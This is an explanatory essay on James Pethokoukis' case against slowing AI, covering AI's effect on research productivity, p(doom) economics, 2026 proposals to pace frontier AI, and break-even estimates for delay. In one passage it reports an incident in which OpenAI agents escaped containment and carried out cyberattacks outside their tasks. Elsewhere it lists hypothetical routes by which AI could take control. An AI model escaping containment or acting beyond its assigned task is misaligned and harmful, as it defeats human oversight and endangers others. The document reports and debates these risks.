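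Mathematics differs from biology mainly in how quickly and reliably it provides feedback. Alpöge's proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Chan and colleagues explain that AI systems in mathematics and coding can also learn by making many attempts and finding out quickly which succeeded. In biology, the answer may come from an experiment that takes weeks, costs a lot and gives an unclear result. An AI system can't make up for this just by generating more hypotheses.

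The economist Benjamin Jones has worked on how far AI can speed up different fields. According to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, it depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are in the rest. (He is also a lead author of Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude.)

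A simplified example shows how much the share matters. Suppose AI makes reading, reasoning and calculation ten times faster and leaves everything else alone. If those tasks take up 90 percent of the time in a mathematics project, the project goes 5.3 times faster. If they take up 30 percent of the time in a biology project, it goes only 1.4 times faster. If AI did those tasks instantly, the mathematics project would go ten times faster, but the biology project would still go only about 1.4 times faster.

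Robots could speed up research by running experiments around the clock. In *The Robotics Bottleneck* (2026), Pethokoukis writes that we are plausibly in "the very early days" of humanoid robots, which may have further to go than some AI enthusiasts think. Laboratories don't need humanoids to automate routine work, since a robotic arm can already fill sample tubes. But robots can't make cells grow faster, and a mouse study of aging would still take years.

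### Seven hours a week

Most scientists use AI for more ordinary help. The month Pethokoukis wrote about AI and science productivity, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published a study of the subject, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). It combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a survey of scientists, and records of more than 2,600 specialized AI models. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

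Nearly half of them used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Someone who can do 40 hours of work in 33 can do about 21 percent more in a 40-hour week. If research effort has to double every 13 years, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, a single gain of 21 percent covers about three and a half years of the required increase.

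The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

The study's more important finding for Pethokoukis is that nearly half the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and to checking results, including the AI's own. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Scientific American), Hall likewise reports that AI isn't helping as much in the lab.

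OpenAI found a similar pattern. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Even so, 98 percent of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is not surprising.

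### More papers, narrower science

Individual scientists can become more productive without science as a whole advancing faster. James Evans of the University of Chicago and three co-authors examined 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but on fewer topics, according to Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026).

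Evans and his colleagues measured the range of topics by using a language model to place papers on a kind of map, with similar papers close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered about 5 percent less of the map than equal-sized samples of papers that didn't. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws researchers to questions that others have already studied heavily. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a similar shift toward safer questions.

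The threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect on output, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories were likely to adopt AI sooner and publish more anyway. Much of the AI in the sample is also older than today's language models. The 5 percent narrowing is modest, and perhaps worth accepting if AI brings much faster progress on the remaining questions. AlphaFold broadened research instead, by drawing biologists toward proteins they had neglected.

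Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger objection in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while scientific progress by most measures stayed level or slowed. If the obstacle is that scientists can't absorb, check and build on so many papers, AI that produces even more could slow progress further. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

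They also worry that scientists who rely on AI without understanding its methods may make more mistakes of a kind that reviewers already struggle to catch. In earlier work they found such mistakes affecting 294 papers across 17 fields that had adopted machine learning. In each case, information from the test had leaked into the training data, so the model looked more accurate than it was, like students who had seen the exam questions in advance.

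The mathematical results are a good answer to part of this. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is an advance by any measure, and a computer caught any errors before other mathematicians had to build on the proof. The worry about understanding is harder to answer. The original proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, although a 76,000-line version followed within days.

In laboratory science, where computers cannot verify results, the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to a tollbooth looks much like the backlog that Google's researchers found. In October 2025, Pethokoukis listed generative AI, mRNA vaccines and reusable rockets, and asked the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey whether it was too soon to worry about the end of progress. Frey responded with a historical version of the objection, saying that hardly any technology should have done more for discovery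 than computers and the internet, yet research productivity kept falling.

AI may break that pattern because it can take over some of the reasoning, while earlier computers mainly helped people search, calculate and communicate. But in biology, the gain will depend heavily on whether laboratories can test ideas as fast as AI produces them. That will take money for equipment, staff and replication, as well as better models.

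## What he says slowing AI would cost

In March 2025, Pethokoukis read an economics paper which implied that people shouldn't build the most advanced AI at all. In his reply, *The economics of AI apocalypse* (2025), he wrote that some people who worry about AI talk calmly of pauses and guardrails but want to end its development. His case against them is based on opportunity cost, the benefits that people would lose or wait longer for if AI slowed down. He made much of that case in the reply and in an essay two months earlier.

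### A model that accepts almost no risk

The paper was *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner (2025). "P(doom)" is shorthand for the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Growiec and Prettner consider transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people. In Pethokoukis' summary, this AI might take control because people hand decisions over to it to be more efficient, or because it pursues goals that conflict with human welfare.

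Either way, the economists see five routes to disaster. The AI might:

- not care about people
- use too narrow a definition of human welfare
- include something harmful in that definition
- let the side effects of growth build up until they are lethal
- stop working once people can no longer manage without it

Expert guesses at the probability range from zero to almost 100 percent, and the heads of leading AI companies have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate in February 2025 was a 9 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 8 of the 9 percentage points.

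Growiec and Prettner then ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for enormous wealth. If people are as risk-averse as research suggests, the answer is less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. Even if people are much less risk-averse, a rational society would give up more than 90 percent of its consumption to remove the danger. The paper put actual spending on AI safety at $50 million in 2020.

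A simplified example, which is not their model, shows why the acceptable risk can be so low. Extinction scores 0 and life at today's income scores 6. If making everyone a hundred times richer raised the score to 10.6, people should accept up to a 43 percent risk of extinction in exchange, because a 57 percent chance of 10.6 is worth about 6. But extra money usually matters less the more people have. If no amount of wealth could raise the score above 7, the acceptable risk would fall to 14 percent. It would fall to about one in 100,000 if life at today's income scored 100,000 and unlimited wealth still added only one point.

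Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much governments should spend to reduce the danger. Pethokoukis reports that Jones' answer was at least 1 percent of economic output every year. Jones estimates the ideal at around 16 percent, with an average of 8 percent across many sets of assumptions. For comparison, he estimates that countries in effect gave up about 4 percent of output to deal with COVID-19, which posed a relatively small risk of death.

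US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes these figures less surprising. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth over $100,000 to each person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money can buy, which nobody knows.

### His objections

Pethokoukis objects that the paper's conclusions depend on assumptions about risk and the value of the future that nobody can prove, and that small changes to them give different recommendations. The example above supports him, since one change to the value of extra wealth cut the acceptable risk by two-thirds. But uncertainty isn't a reason to assume the risk is acceptable. Even the bottom of Jones' range would mean spending about $300 billion a year for the United States, thousands of times what the paper says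 was spent in 2020.

He also thinks Growiec and Prettner are too dismissive of the dangers people already face without transformative AI, such as climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. He suggests that advanced AI might help with them. This is a better objection, because a slowdown would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. How much it matters depends on how large those dangers are compared with the danger from AI.

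His third objection comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI is not alive and so has no goals and no wish to kill anyone. Pethokoukis agrees that safety researchers too often imagine machines with human-like drives, which he calls "more science fiction than computer science." This is the weakest of the three. None of the five routes to disaster requires an AI system to be alive or to want to survive, since a badly chosen objective or a breakdown would be enough.

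Events since then have also counted against it. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their assigned tasks, and those attacks were real whether or not the agents "wanted" anything.

### Why he thinks faster may be safer

Pethokoukis ended *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!, January 2025) by telling policymakers that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all." He relied on *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell of Stanford. They argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run, because it shortens the time people spend at dangerous stages and makes societies richer, so they can afford more protection.

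Pethokoukis gives the example of ten steps toward safe AI, which might take five years or twenty. If each year carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is much lower on the faster path, at about 5 percent over five years compared with about 18 percent over twenty.

If the danger instead comes from each new step, because each one produces a system nobody has used before, a 1 percent risk per step gives a total of just under 10 percent at either speed. If hurrying leaves less time for testing and doubles the risk of each step, the total rises to 18 percent. Early nuclear weapons, which Pethokoukis mentions, fit the first case fairly well, because they were a standing danger until people improved the safeguards. The main fear about superintelligence is closer to the second case.

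The paper is also about technology as a whole, and Pethokoukis describes it as a warning against broad deceleration "compared to targeted regulation." A slowdown limited to the most capable AI models might count as targeted regulation, so his argument doesn't rule one out.

Pethokoukis fairly reports that Charles Jones disagrees with Aschenbrenner and Trammell. Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, unless AI could also help people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the lives at risk. This suggests that medicine is a stronger basis for Pethokoukis' argument than economic growth, since extra income is worth less as people get richer, while an extra year of healthy life keeps most of its value.

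### What he concedes

In the March 2025 newsletter, Pethokoukis says the most practical use of Growiec and Prettner's paper is to support spending somewhat more on safety research. He adds that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be warranted, an idea he had already raised in his 2023 book. In the meantime, he wants developers to proceed carefully and adjust as they learn. He expects that AI will almost inevitably outpace both corporate governance and government regulation.

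Some of his later newsletters go further. According to Personal Learnings, he argued in May 2025 that the United States should already be talking to China about what happens after artificial general intelligence arrives, although he rejected a preemptive pause. That July he criticized the Trump administration's AI plan for not addressing how to govern superintelligence. He has also interviewed people who think disaster is likely, including James Miller, who puts the chance above 90 percent.

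In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), Pethokoukis responded to alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some in the White House were considering a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which companies would need approval before releasing a model. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, he proposes instead that companies publish their safety practices and let outsiders verify them. He thinks approval requirements would protect the largest companies from competition.

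Pethokoukis accepts a public role in AI safety, as long as developers don't have to wait for permission. A report card would make patients wait only slightly longer. It would also do little to stop a company from carrying on after it disclosed a serious danger.

### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, more than a thousand people in the AI industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier," as Pethokoukis noted in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026). He restated his support for continued progress and doubted that government would delay it much, for reasons including political polarization and competition with China. But he conceded that warnings from chief executives, anger about data centers and the OpenAI incident might together produce a slowdown.

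In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," according to Day.

Amodei is an awkward opponent for Pethokoukis because he wants to go more slowly even though he expects more from AI in medicine than Pethokoukis does. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has also thought about the harm delay can do. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

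Amodei followed this with legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include mandatory testing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and government power to block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

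In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much delay that waiting period would cause. He works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2040* scenario. He uses the group's model and makes the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Under those conditions, AI would take over AI research about two months later than it otherwise would, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. Lifland thinks this delay is far too short. He favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement.

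The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI," as quoted by Pethokoukis in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026). The bill has not become law. Reason reported in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development.

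A few months' wait and a permanent ban have very different costs, and an argument against one may not work against the other.

### His replies to critics

In August 2026, Pethokoukis answered an essay by Gregory Conti, a Princeton political scientist, in Compact. The magazine brings together critics of liberalism from left and right. Pethokoukis "couldn't disagree more" with Conti's view that conservatives should oppose advances in AI.

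Ten days earlier, in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he had distinguished ordinary people who dislike a new data center from professional activists. He wrote that neighbors worry about power, land and water, while the activists are Down Wing "through and through" and use data centers to attack AI. He thinks they really oppose the freedom to pursue material progress through technology. He also compared warnings about AI to earlier claims that climate change threatened human extinction.

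In September, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a ban on superintelligence to people across the political spectrum who are averse to the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, he considers it inevitable that they would ask for a permanent ban.

He may be right about some of his opponents' motives, but their motives aren't evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous. Aversion to markets and technology also can't explain why Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have made fortunes from both, want to slow down.

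In his October essay, *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, Pethokoukis compares two science fiction series. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, humanity revolts against thinking machines and forbids anyone to build another. Pethokoukis prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which the greater threat during a crisis is that frightened people will make rash mistakes. He believes slow growth has fed populism, because people who see little growth assume that someone else's gain must be their loss. He fears what another decade or two of slow growth might do to American politics. On this view, slowing AI would harm politics as well as medicine and the economy.

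In the same essay, however, Pethokoukis writes that advanced AI can speed up the economy even without progress toward intelligence beyond the human level. If so, a ban on superintelligence alone would leave much of that growth in place, which supports the other side. The loss would be greater if the ban also reached today's systems, so the bill's "precursor" traits matter.

### How much a delay would have to achieve

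Pethokoukis makes the argument most fully in two essays, from January and March 2025, but he doesn't estimate in either one how many lives or how much income would be lost to a year's delay. His estimate of what the Great Downshift cost American households is the closest he comes, but it covers the past.

Pethokoukis has imagined a hopeful scenario in which AI raises economic growth by 1.5 percentage points for an extended period. If that started a year late, a $30 trillion economy would produce roughly $450 billion less each year for as long as the faster growth lasted.

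For lives, the following calculation is this reference's own and does not come from Pethokoukis. Suppose that delaying AI by a year means one million people die whom new medicines would have saved. About eight billion people are alive now, and extinction would kill all of them. The delay then breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by:

*1 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8,000*

That is 0.0125 percentage points. The million is only an assumption, about a tenth of the number of people who die of cancer each year. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

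| Assumption | Lives lost to the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Four-month delay | 333,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Ten-year delay | 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| One-year delay, but three-quarters of the medical progress continues | 250,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| One-year delay, and AI would have prevented half of all deaths | 30 million | 1 in 270 |

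Counting years of life instead of lives would make delay look better, because new medicines would mostly help older people. If each person saved gained ten years, and the average person alive today has forty left, the one-year delay would have to lower the risk by only 1 in 32,000.

Pethokoukis' point about existing dangers is a reason not to delay AI. Metaculus figures put extinction risk from causes other than AI at about one percentage point by 2100, or roughly 1 in 7,500 a year. If advanced AI would remove all of that risk as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 1 in 3,900 to break even, for example from 8 percent to about 7.97 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the other dangers are greater, and his estimates would raise the required reduction to about 1 in 1,000. Pethokoukis' objection therefore matters, but both reductions are small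 next to the 8 or 10 percentage points of risk that the same sources attribute to AI.

Someone who thinks the total risk from AI is below 1 in 8,000 should reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't make up for the lives lost to the delay. Andreessen presumably puts the risk that low, but Pethokoukis probably doesn't, since he supports a moonshot on safety.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make extinction far worse. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends leaving them out, arguing that faster AI could bring medicine and prosperity to billions of people alive today and that people rarely consider the next billion years when they make other decisions. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question in favor of speed, because the 1 in 8,000 figure already excludes everyone not yet born.

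### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

A slowdown is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that it could. Learning to control each new generation of AI takes time, and if the next generation arrives before that work is done, people may not survive it. AI systems can do much of the safety research, but they need time too. Carlsmith says that opponents who admit the next generation could realistically arrive too soon, but still reject restraint, are in effect planning to die if it does.

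He therefore wants governments to start "building the brakes" so they can slow AI down if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is a good reply to Pethokoukis' complaint about unprovable assumptions, because people can prepare for disaster without agreeing on how likely it is, and preparing delays very few medicines.

Carlsmith also explains how restraint could backfire. Governments can track the specialized chips used for AI, but better algorithms are much harder to detect, and they make any computing power outside the rules more useful over time. International controls could concentrate power in a few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian states that cheat. Progress could also build up during a slowdown and then reach an unprepared society all at once.

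Pethokoukis shares the worry about authoritarian states. According to Personal Learnings, he thinks that if China developed artificial general intelligence, the world would be far worse for human freedom, perhaps irreparably. His AEI colleague Hal Brands is more open to slowing down. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Brands argues that if Washington is considering a slowdown, it must make a serious effort to ensure that China holds back too.

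### Postponed cures and permanent bans

The most important objection to Pethokoukis' argument is that a delay postpones most of AI's benefits, while extinction would end them forever. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a researcher who has long argued for taking a slowdown seriously, lists the objections to it that she has heard. One is the joking question of whether people should never build powerful AI and just die when the sun swallows the Earth. This is a reason not to give up powerful AI forever, but it has little force against building it a few years later.

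Pethokoukis' best answer is that restraint can last for decades, as he thinks it did with American nuclear power. A permanent ban would make the loss certain. If it removed an 8 percent chance of extinction, it would save 640 million lives on average. If AI would have prevented a million deaths a year, it would take 640 years to prevent that many. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, as Amodei's hopes might imply, it would take about 21 years. People who expect the most from AI in medicine therefore have the strongest reason to oppose a permanent ban, even if they support a short delay.

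Critics can also reply that slowing the development of frontier models need not stop medical research. AlphaFold is a specialized system, so a rule about the most capable general models wouldn't have prevented Google DeepMind from building it. This reply was stronger a few years ago. Robin, the AI scientist that proposed a treatment for blindness, runs on general language models, and general models have also produced many of 2026's mathematical results. If scientists increasingly depend on these models, slowing their development will slow research too.

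How much a rule would slow research depends on what it restricts. Amodei's waiting period would restrict using a new model to build better AI, but biologists could still use that model to study a disease. They would lose time only because later models would arrive a few months late. A ban on training more capable models would deny biologists those models altogether.
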